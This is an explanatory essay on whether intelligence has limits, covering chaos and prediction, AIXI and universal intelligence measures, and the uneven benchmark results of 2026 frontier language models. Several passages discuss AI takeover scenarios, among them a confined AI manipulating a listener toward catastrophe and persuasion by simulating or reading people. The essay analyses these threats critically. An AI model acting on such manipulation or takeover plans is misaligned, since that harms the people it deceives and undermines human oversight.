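A system could be more than slightly better than people overall without being omniscient. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) acknowledges that people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable. A system that worked like a million tireless engineers could not forecast next month's storms, but it could design far better engines than any existing company.

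Critics of the argument also object that humans cannot predict chaotic systems either, yet they dominate animals that live under the same weather. Chaos would protect people from a more capable system only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. The learned weather models are some evidence that they have not, since the models found new ways to forecast from records that meteorologists already had.

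### Predicting and steering

A capable planner can often choose a plan that does not depend on the unpredictable step. AI Impacts' pinball article claims that without prediction a player cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, but its own account of professional pinball suggests otherwise. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They score highly because they keep the ball out of the parts of the board where its path is chaotic. Similarly, a farmer who builds a greenhouse no longer needs to know the date of the first frost.

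Where avoidance is impossible, a planner may still be able to steer. Suppose the player can nudge the ball after every bounce, with a camera that locates it to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error grows to about half a millimetre by the next disk (somewhat more if the ball strikes off centre), and the player then corrects it. The player can keep doing this for a million bounces. To forecast even a hundred bounces from the launch, the player would have to place the ball to within about 10⁻⁷² metres, a distance with no physical meaning. The horizon still limits how long a player who steers can go without looking. With this camera, the player could skip a correction or two, but not four in a row.

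Sensitivity can even help, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used leftover fuel and repeated passes of the Moon to redirect a solar-wind satellite, ISEE-3, toward a comet, which it reached in 1985. The satellite did not have enough fuel left to go there directly.

Steering a system requires observing it continually, acting quickly and pushing hard enough, and opponents may push back. People can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but AI Impacts points out that controlling it would take new adjustments every day to keep up with the growing errors. Someone who lost contact with the system would soon lose control of it.

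These requirements rule out one kind of plan that appears in stories about AI. In AI Impacts' version, a confined AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could calculate such a chain in advance, although a system that could watch events and intervene along the way would not need to.

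The same distinction applies to manipulation. AI Impacts reports that errors in a simulation of chaotic neurons typically grow by a factor of $e$ in less than a second. If an AI simulated a person's brain to find the most persuasive sentence, the simulation would quickly diverge from the real brain, at least wherever the brain behaves chaotically. This is a good objection to mind control by simulation, but a weaker one to ordinary persuasion, which doesn't require simulating neurons. A swindler knows what many people tend to fall for, and he can change his approach when he sees how the victim reacts.

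### Engineers and chief executives

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply a related argument to leadership. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, such as software engineering. But they think its advantage will shrink as plans reach further into the future, because beyond some point the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They doubt that a company run entirely by AI would do much better than one with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers.

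Part of their evidence is Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. The table lists several occupations with their average scores, in standard deviations above the general average, and their earnings.

| Occupation | Test score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
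| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |

The heads of large companies score lower than doctors on the ability to process information, but earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if this ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

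The table also contains evidence against their argument. They classify a job as long-range if its decisions have effects far into the future or affect many people. The head of a large company affects more people than the head of a small one, yet average scores rise with company size, from +0.4 to +0.85. AI Impacts offers another explanation for the overall pattern. If companies want both intelligence and charisma, and few candidates have a lot of both, they will often hire people whose intelligence is only moderately high. Differences among Swedish men are also a weak guide to what would happen far outside the human range.

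AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence may bring smaller gains over long time horizons, but denies that those gains fall to almost nothing, partly because good rules of thumb are hard to find. It therefore thinks people with narrow AI tools are unlikely to compete effectively with a superintelligent system.

In a contest, a slightly better forecast can be enough to gain an advantage. In June 1944, Allied forecasters expected a short break in the storms over the English Channel, and German forecasters did not, though neither side could have forecast the weather for July. The Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June, while Erwin Rommel, who commanded the German defences there, was at home for his wife's birthday. Early advantages can also accumulate. A company that makes slightly better decisions every month can reinvest the profits, even if it can never predict more than a month ahead.

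## AIXI: the theoretical upper limit of intelligence

Chaos limits what anyone can predict about a pinball or the weather, and the limit differs for each system. Some computer scientists have looked for an upper limit that covers every task. Their best-known answer is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI has the highest possible score on one measure of intelligence, but no computer can run it. The mathematics gives less support to an upper limit among systems that people could build.

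### Scoring an agent on every task

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of the paper's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses the number of heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. A player who always guesses one head wins half the time, while always guessing two wins a quarter of the time.

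The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, which never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself.

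The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

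The measure favours breadth. Deep Blue scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because Deep Blue can only play chess and the crude program learns a little in almost every environment.

### How AIXI predicts and plans

AIXI chooses each action in four steps:

1. It considers every program that could be its environment and gives each a starting weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$.
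2. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the program gave to everything observed so far. A program that ruled out something that happened drops to zero.
3. It works through every possible series of future actions and responses, and uses the updated weights to calculate the expected reward of each plan. A plan can depend on what AIXI learns along the way.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

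Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. If an unfamiliar action might reveal a better source of reward, AIXI already counts that possibility in the action's favour.

Legg and Hutter's paper illustrates this with a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note.

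Suppose that after twelve rounds AIXI has only two programs left to consider. In one, yes always pays. The other is the same except for the gun in round 13, and describing that exception takes six more bits, so its weight is 1/64 as large. Both programs made the same predictions for twelve rounds, so the evidence has not changed this ratio. If money is the only reward, saying yes to all eight remaining notes is worth

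$$\frac{64}{65} \times \$80 \approx \$78.77$$

Refusing the thirteenth note and accepting the other seven is worth $70. AIXI therefore says yes, and the questioner shoots it. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive. So AIXI does not score highest in every environment, even though no agent has a higher weighted average score.

### A maximum that no computer can reach

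AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because of how they defined intelligence. They derived the measure from AIXI's equations. It weights environments exactly as AIXI does before observing anything, and AIXI does whatever is best on average under those weights. Legg and Hutter therefore had to argue separately that their definition is a good one.

No computer can run AIXI, because no general method can find the shortest program for everything. A short program might run for a billion years before printing anything, and no method can always tell whether it ever will. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that this also makes it hard to turn the measure into a practical test. Programs can approximate AIXI from below and improve as they get more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues say that the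 simple versions would need their resources to grow very rapidly to make steady gains.

Computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. A table of AIXI's choices for its first thousand turns, with an entry for every possible history, would be finite, so an ordinary program could follow it. A bound used in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) implies that such a program would lose at most the share of the total score that depends on later turns. A longer table would bring the program closer to AIXI's score. Nobody can work out all the entries, but programs that contain them exist mathematically.

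Computable agents therefore have an upper limit on this measure, set by its definition, but no highest scorer, just as the numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on are all below 1 but have no largest member. However, a single computer with $N$ bits of memory can store at most $2^N$ programs, and at least one of those must score highest. To do better, the system would need a larger computer.

### Why AIXI still has to learn

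AIXI starts with a method of learning but no facts. If it played chess for the first time, it would have to work out the rules from what happened, and a club player would probably win the early games. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI should be compared with an untrained learning algorithm, or given the same training data as the system it is compared with.

For pure prediction, it is possible to calculate how many mistakes such a learner can make. Suppose a program $K$ bits long produces a sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor considers all the programs that fit the digits so far and forecasts whatever the weighted majority of them predict. This is a simple version of a method that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, and AIXI extends that method from prediction to action. Whenever the predictor is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight have just failed, and it discards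 them. The total weight was at most 1 to begin with, so after $n$ mistakes it is at most $2^{-n}$. But the true program never fails, and its weight is $2^{-K}$, so

$$2^{-K} \leq 2^{-n}, \quad \text{which means} \quad n \leq K$$

A process with a 1,000-bit description can therefore cause at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it runs. This learning is very fast, but it still requires experience, because nothing distinguishes the true program from the other simple ones before the data arrive.

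The guarantee is weaker when the agent has to act, because AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. Researchers once conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but Laurent Orseau showed that it does not always. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that extra exploration can reduce the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. A modified agent can therefore do better than AIXI at eventually learning to act well.

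### A sequence that defeats any predictor

Solomonoff's method can learn any sequence that a program can produce, but no predictor that runs on a computer can. If a program reads a string of 0s and 1s and forecasts the next digit, someone with a copy can run it, write down the opposite of its forecast, and repeat this forever. The program will be wrong about every digit of the resulting sequence.

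Suppose each digit of a sequence is chosen to be the opposite of what a predictor forecasts, and the predictor always forecasts the digit that has appeared more often, or 0 when there is a tie. It first forecasts 0, so the first digit is 1. It then forecasts 1, so the second digit is 0. The digits are now tied, so the cycle repeats and the sequence continues as 101010…. A better predictor would recognise this simple pattern, but the same method produces another sequence that defeats that predictor too. Adding randomness only helps a predictor do about as well as flipping a coin. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem because no program can compute its forecasts, so no program can produce the opposite of them.

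In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) uses this argument to show that powerful predictors have to be complex. The defeating sequence has a short description, since it needs only the predictor's own program and an instruction to reverse each forecast. So a predictor $p$ with a complexity of $K(p)$ always fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself. If $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, then

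$$K(p) \geq n - c$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $n$. Legg also shows that predictors only slightly more complex than $n$ can do the job. For every computable predictor there is therefore a more general one, which has to be more complex once $n$ is large enough. This is true even if the predictors have unlimited time, memory and data, and even though Legg requires only that they stop making mistakes eventually. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always forecasts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however complicated its beginning. But no simple predictor can learn them all.

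Beyond a certain point, nobody could prove that a predictor was this general. Suppose mathematicians wanted a predictor that provably learned every sequence of complexity up to a million bits. A short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. The program would need to contain only the search procedure, the axioms, and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. But the predictor would have a complexity of about a million bits, and a program cannot print something much more complex than itself. So no such proof exists, unless the axioms take nearly a million bits to write down. Legg estimates that with ordinary axioms, such proofs become impossible at a complexity of around 1,000 bits. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

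In a related result from 1967, Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For one of his problems, any program that solves it can be replaced by another that takes at most the logarithm of the original time on all but finitely many inputs. If the first program takes a billion steps on an input where this holds, the second takes at most 30. A third program improves on the second in the same way, and so on without end.

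These problems are artificial, and each improvement may begin only at inputs far too large for anyone to use. Any single input also has a smallest possible number of steps. Many ordinary problems have a known limit. To sort 1,000 items by comparing them in pairs, any method needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 8,977. Blum's theorem shows that some tasks allow an endless series of improvements, but no method can reduce merge sort's worst-case number of comparisons here by more than about 5%.

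### Whether such sequences matter in practice

Legg's own results suggest that sequences that only a complex predictor can learn would almost never occur outside a proof, because they take too long to compute. A single short predictor can learn any sequence that some program can compute using no more than $2^n$ steps for digit $n$. For the hundredth digit, that limit allows $2^{100}$ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second.

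But the short predictor is far slower than the processes it predicts. To forecast the hundredth digit, it runs every program of up to 99 bits for $2^{100}$ steps each, about 10⁶⁰ steps in all. A real system could not do this, so it could still fail on sequences that take little computation to produce, as the majority predictor failed on 101010….

Real systems can also meet opponents who look for such failures. The program that beat KataGo had a similar advantage, since it trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. A system could protect itself by keeping its program secret, randomizing some of its choices, as good poker players do, or learning from its losses. If it did all three, an opponent might never find the task that defeats it, although such a task would still exist.

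### Averaging over every possible problem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known "no free lunch" theorem. They proved that if every possible problem counts equally, all search methods do equally well on average. The same is true of prediction. For example, take all 16 sequences of four binary digits. Whatever digits have appeared so far, half of the sequences that fit them continue with 0 and half with 1. Every predictor therefore gets an average of two digits right out of four, so a superintelligent system would score the same as guessing by coin flip.

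Some critics have argued that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it does not apply to their measure, which does not give all environments equal weight.

Equal weighting is also a strange assumption about the world. There are $2^{100}$ sequences of 100 binary digits but fewer than $2^{90}$ programs shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a description that short. An average that weights all sequences equally is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, in which earlier digits don't help predict later ones. Our world does not seem to be like this, since Newton's laws can be written in a few lines and astronomers have used them to predict eclipses for centuries. The theorem does show that a method can be better than others only in worlds that suit it.

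However, rejecting equal weights does not justify Legg and Hutter's weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Simple theories have often worked well in physics, but this is evidence about our world and does not show how to average over all possible worlds.

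### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Mathematicians therefore fix a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, before they measure complexity. Switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of a translator program. This does little harm to prediction, because a 1,000-bit translator raises the limit on mistakes by at most 1,000.

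For an agent that acts, the choice of reference machine can matter permanently. Leike and Hutter construct reference machines that make AIXI follow almost any rule, such as "always press the left button". Such a machine gives nearly all the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but never gives reward again after the agent breaks it. Suppose this world has 99% of the weight and ordinary worlds share the other 1%. If pressing left brings 0.3 of the maximum reward, AIXI presses left, because its expected reward for pressing right is at most 0.01. While it keeps pressing left, the two kinds of world look the same, so it never gets evidence that the punishment isn't real. It would press right only if its expected reward from pressing left fell to about 0.01.

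An AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum when its intelligence is measured with another. Any program that an ordinary computer can run can score close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", and their criticism carries some weight because Hutter invented AIXI. They add that AIXI may still be useful as a standard, but only relative to a chosen machine.

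They also prove that, regardless of weights, no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Whenever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards one and punishes the other. "Better at every task" therefore makes sense only for a limited set of tasks, such as those people care about.

These machines are arguably contrived, because the rule has to be built in from the start. In 2007, Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, but admitted nobody had an elegant way to say which machine was simplest. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the practical remedy may be to train a system on as much data as possible from the sources that matter. This could produce a very capable system, but it would not show that all reasonable measures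 agree on which agent is best.

### How near people are to the bound

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) notes that his measure of intelligence runs from 0 to 1 and that AIXI has the top score. At face value, this upper limit would make an intelligence explosion impossible. He compares the situation to a world where the only activity is noughts and crosses. Anyone can learn the best strategy, and after that a faster computer makes no difference.

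Hutter then imagines a world that contains only chess. That world also has a best strategy, which is to search every line to the end of the game, but this takes so much computation that in practice players can only get closer to it. Suppose that a program's intelligence $I$ equals the time $t$, so that it rises steadily to the maximum of 1 at $t = 1$, without an explosion. On the scale $1/(1-I)$, the same program scores 2 when $I$ is 0.5, 1,000 when $I$ is 0.999, and infinity at the end. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since perfect play does not seem infinitely better than play just short of it. He adds that a tiny lead might still decide which of several near-perfect agents survives, much as a fraction of a second decides a race.

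There may still be room for large improvements below this bound. Legg and Hutter cap the reward from each environment at 1, and their weights add up to no more than 1, so the scoring rule itself keeps every score at or below 1. The weights also give very little credit for complicated tasks. If the shortest program for the rules of chess has 1,000 bits, perfect play adds at most $2^{-1000}$, about $10^{-301}$, to a player's score. A million other tasks of the same complexity would together add less than $10^{-295}$. A person and a machine could therefore get almost the same score from these tasks and still differ greatly in their ability at chess, medicine and engineering.

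Hutter doubts that humans are close to the upper limit of intelligence. He allows that we may be "already near-optimal goal achievers", because behaviour that once looked irrational often makes sense once people understand the goal behind it. But humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, and he knows of no good argument that humans are close to the top. If they were, more advanced minds would differ from them mainly in speed and information, and people could record what those minds did and follow it in slow motion.

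Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expects machines to surpass humans but doubts that their intelligence will then grow exponentially. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to a limit, but little reason to think that the limits must be far beyond it. He suggests that intelligence may have limits that emerge from its complexity, and compares them to Dunbar's number, an estimate based on primate brain sizes that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. A series of improvements can also have a limit. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, the total approaches a fixed value and never passes it.

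Walsh also points to problems whose difficulty grows faster than computing power. If a problem of size $n$ takes $2^n$ steps, making the computer a thousand times as fast increases the largest manageable $n$ by only about ten. He admits that clever shortcuts often work well in practice, but says there are fundamental limits to how good they can be. In one type of puzzle, for example, each condition allows seven of the eight possible settings of three switches. Setting every switch at random satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that no fast method can guarantee a noticeably larger share, even for puzzles that have a complete solution, unless a large family of other hard problems also has fast solutions, which most computer scientists doubt.

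Yampolskiy (2017) replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that limits certainly exist but may be too far away to matter. A system could look to people as if it were undergoing an intelligence explosion long before it came near them. Problems that no computer can solve are not an obstacle either, because a superintelligent system doesn't have to solve them, and there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also points out that shrinking improvements can still add up without limit, as in

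$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = \infty$$

This is correct, but the sum grows very slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20, so a process that improved at this rate would have no upper limit but might seem to have stopped.

Some of Yampolskiy's other suggestions are weaker. He mentions that physical constants might change, and that quantum computers might avoid the limits Walsh describes. But Legg and Hutter note that an ordinary computer, given enough time, can compute anything a quantum computer can, and nobody has shown that quantum computers can solve all of the hard problems quickly.

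Neither of them shows where the limits are, and the distance between human performance and the limit probably varies from task to task. People have reached the limit in noughts and crosses but are far below it in chess. Walsh's uncertainty is reasonable for a task that no machine yet does better than people, but where machines already far outperform people, the limit cannot be close to the human level.

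### Speed, memory and accuracy

Another argument against a final peak of intelligence is that no single design could be best at everything, because designers have to trade good qualities against one another. A system that answers quickly has less time to check its work, and one that stores many answers in advance needs more memory.

Codebreaking provides an exact example. In 1980 Martin Hellman described a way to find a secret key among $N$ possibilities by preparing a table beforehand. If the table takes $M$ units of memory and each search takes $T$ steps, then

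$$T M^2 = N^2$$

A codebreaker searching a trillion possible keys could use 10⁸ units of memory and 10⁸ steps, or 10¹⁰ units and only 10⁴ steps. Which is better depends on the price of memory and how soon the codebreaker needs the answer.

Hutter describes a similar trade-off between thinking and observing. If an agent speeds up while its surroundings do not, it can think longer about each observation, but it receives less new information for each hour of its own thinking. If the surroundings speed up instead, it learns more between decisions but has less time to consider each one.

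The argument applies to a single fixed design, but a system can store several designs and switch between them. A computer can load one program for fast chess and another for slow chess, whereas a decathlete has to use the same body for sprinting and the shot put. The computer needs room for both programs and has to choose the right one, but this may take up very little of a large computer's capacity. Near-perfection is relative to the time available, so a system could be near-perfect at both kinds of chess even if its fast play was weaker than its slow play.

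The trade-off is harder to avoid when tasks compete for the same resources. A system that spends time learning chemistry has less time to learn law, and one that fills its memory with chess positions has less room for anything else. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, although AIXI must win once the set is broad enough. The best program for a computer of fixed size therefore depends on how much each task counts.

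## Frontier language models: uneven ability across tasks

AIXI exists only as mathematics. The most general systems anyone can run are frontier language models, the most capable models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The same model can prove theorems, write software, summarise contracts and play games it has never seen. If very capable systems tend to be about equally good at everything, these models should show some sign of it. In 2026 their abilities were still uneven, although how uneven they looked depended a good deal on how people tested them.

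### GPT-6 Astra on mathematics and puzzle games

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. One of its best results was on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) from the research group Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote its problems to resemble research, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected edition with 43 problems, so it missed about one.

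GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to try things, work out the rules and guess what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for the model.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published a second score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day. This complicates what seems a clear case of uneven ability, in which a system can do research mathematics but gets stuck in games that people can solve. The two runs used different harnesses, which are the programs that show the model each screen, pass on its moves and control what it retains. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories so that they still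 fit.

OpenAI had complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which by OpenAI's account had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Yet in one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With OpenAI's own harness, Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but its complaint is plausible, because a person who kept forgetting how they had reasoned about earlier moves would also play badly.

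The headline of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) slightly overstates the harness's role. The harness accounts for the 37 points between Astra's two scores, but the model still has to work out the rules of each game. ARC Prize observed that Astra described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost $26,098, compared with $48,090 for the medium-effort run, because the model needed fewer moves.

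How much room a model has to improve at a task depends on the resources it has. Astra was near-perfect at the games with the harness that let it keep its reasoning, but had plenty of room to improve with the one that made it rely on its notes. The lower score may still reflect a real weakness, since deciding what to write down is also a skill.

### Why the percentages do not share a scale

Astra's scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 measure different things, so the 35-point gap doesn't show that Astra was that much better at mathematics than at games. The FrontierMath score is the share of problems that the model solves. The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on the number of moves, and 100% means finishing every game as efficiently as people do.

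A percentage also depends on how hard the designers made the test. If Epoch replaced half of its problems with school algebra, every model's score would rise although no model had improved. Most people would score zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, but people can solve the ARC-AGI-3 games. So compared with ordinary people, Astra was far ahead in mathematics and behind in games played with the Standard harness, which the 35-point gap doesn't show.

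Scores near the top of a scale can hide improvement. If a model misses only one problem in 43, even a far better mathematician could score only about two percentage points higher. Draws between strong chess engines hide improvement in a similar way. A low score leaves more room to see progress, but it may result from a single obstacle, such as poor notes, that affects every game.

### A profile of GPT-6.2 Astra

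In November 2026 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the Brazilian news report *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (TecStudio, 2026), it was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize confirmed the score. The report does not name the harness, so the result may not be comparable with the earlier 62.7%.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) and Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) give the same model's results on other tests. The table also includes the website Arena's ranking by users' votes, which the Chinese technology site ITHome reported at the end of November. Several rows compare the model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

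| Test | Kind of task | Result for GPT-6.2 Astra | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzle games | 100% | ARC Prize |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional assignments with several steps | 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 | OpenAI |
| Harvey LAB-AA | Legal work based on several documents | More than twice Fable 5.2's pass rate | OpenAI |
| AA-AnalystAgent | Questions about real spreadsheets and reports | 62.5% right on all five attempts | OpenAI |
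| Intelligence Index | A combination of many tests | 62, against 65 for Fable 5.2 | Artificial Analysis |
| Coding Agent Index | Programming | 53, the same as GPT-6 Astra | Artificial Analysis |
| Vals AI's index | A combination of tests | Seventh place | Vals AI |
| Arena, front-end board | Building web pages | Seventh place | Users' votes |

The conditions favour OpenAI in some rows. It chose which of its own results to publish, and the comparison on Agents' Last Exam is inexact because Fable's score excludes nine of the 122 tasks, where a fallback model was used. The main measure on the legal test gives zero to any submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, so even a brilliant lawyer who was occasionally careless would score badly.

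Progress from one Astra model to the next was also uneven. The new model gained 9 points on a test of scientific work and 6.2 points on OpenAI's internal test of office work, but did not improve on the Coding Agent Index. It finished every ARC-AGI-3 game with the best possible score, yet TecStudio relays anecdotal complaints from users that it paused during long tasks to ask strange questions, gave answers that were hard to interpret, and repeated steps in a loop.

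Models rank differently depending on the task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Arena's overall leaderboard and fourth on its front-end leaderboard, while Fable 5.2 was eighth overall and first at front-end work. No OpenAI model was in the overall top ten. The differences are small, since a 25-point lead over eighth place gives the top model an expected score of only 54% against the eighth. ITHome also warns that the votes measure preference rather than ability. The order changes often. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 had just overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index.

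### Right on one attempt and wrong on the next

A model can also be uneven on a single task, which it completes on one attempt and fails on another. The AA-AnalystAgent result hints at this, because GPT-6.2 Astra had to answer a question correctly five times out of five to get credit. The figure of 62.5% fits two very different models. One always gets the same 62.5% of the questions right and always fails the rest. The other has the same chance $p$ of success on every question, in which case

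$$p^5 = 0.625, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.91$$

In the second case, where the errors are random slips, asking each question five times and taking the majority answer would give the right result more than 99% of the time. Repetition would not help in the first case, where the model has blind spots. Random slips are therefore much easier to fix, but you can't tell from one score which kind of error a model makes.

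Time horizons measure how reliably a model completes longer tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. A robot can illustrate the difference. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. If each part is a separate attempt and mistakes are independent, the robot has about a 50% chance of sorting 17 parts in a row without a mistake, because $0.96^{17} \approx 0.5$. For an 80% chance, the run can be at most 5 parts long.

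More generally, if a worker has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute, the 80% horizon is

$$h_{80} = h_{50} \times \log_2 1.25 \approx 0.32\, h_{50}$$

or a bit less than a third of the 50% horizon. For language models, the drop has been larger. METR, a research group that tests AI systems mainly on software tasks, estimated in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15, a ratio of about four. For Claude Opus 4.5, later that year, its first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly eleven. Newer models have longer horizons, so these figures are useful for the ratio and not as a guide to what models can do now.

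Mistakes at a constant rate cannot explain a ratio of eleven. The ratio suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how well they suit the model, so it fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones. METR said that Opus 4.5 had done relatively well on the longer tasks. Uneven ability across tasks therefore explains part of the gap in reliability. A user who could accept failure half the time could hand over nearly five hours of work, but less than half an hour if four attempts in five had to succeed.

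Some researchers think that language models will always become unreliable on long tasks because they write one token after another. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a model's errors grow exponentially with length. If each token has a chance $e$ of being a fatal mistake, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is $(1-e)^n$. If $e$ is one in a thousand, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be correct less than 1% of the time.

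The formula is correct if no mistake can be repaired. But a model that notices a wrong step can go back and correct it, so it doesn't have to get every step right the first time. Models that solve research problems in mathematics must either make fatal mistakes very rarely or catch many of them.

### The case that unevenness will last

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly expected artificial minds to be just as varied and to exceed people in many dimensions, but he thought no single one would be better than people at everything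 people do.

Kelly's main reason is that designers face trade-offs. Some machine can beat an average person at any given physical feat, but no single machine beats that person at all of them. Kelly thought minds would be similar, and that a mind built for everything would be like a Swiss army knife, passable at many things and excellent at none.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, make a more technical version of the argument. In ecology, a species that can live in many environments is rarely the best suited to any of them. In machine learning, training one network on several tasks can help when the tasks are related, but it can also make the network worse at some of them because the tasks compete for the same capacity. The program AlphaFold made large gains in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built it for that one job. Goldfeder and colleagues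 doubt that a system that both predicted protein shapes and folded laundry would match a specialist at either task.

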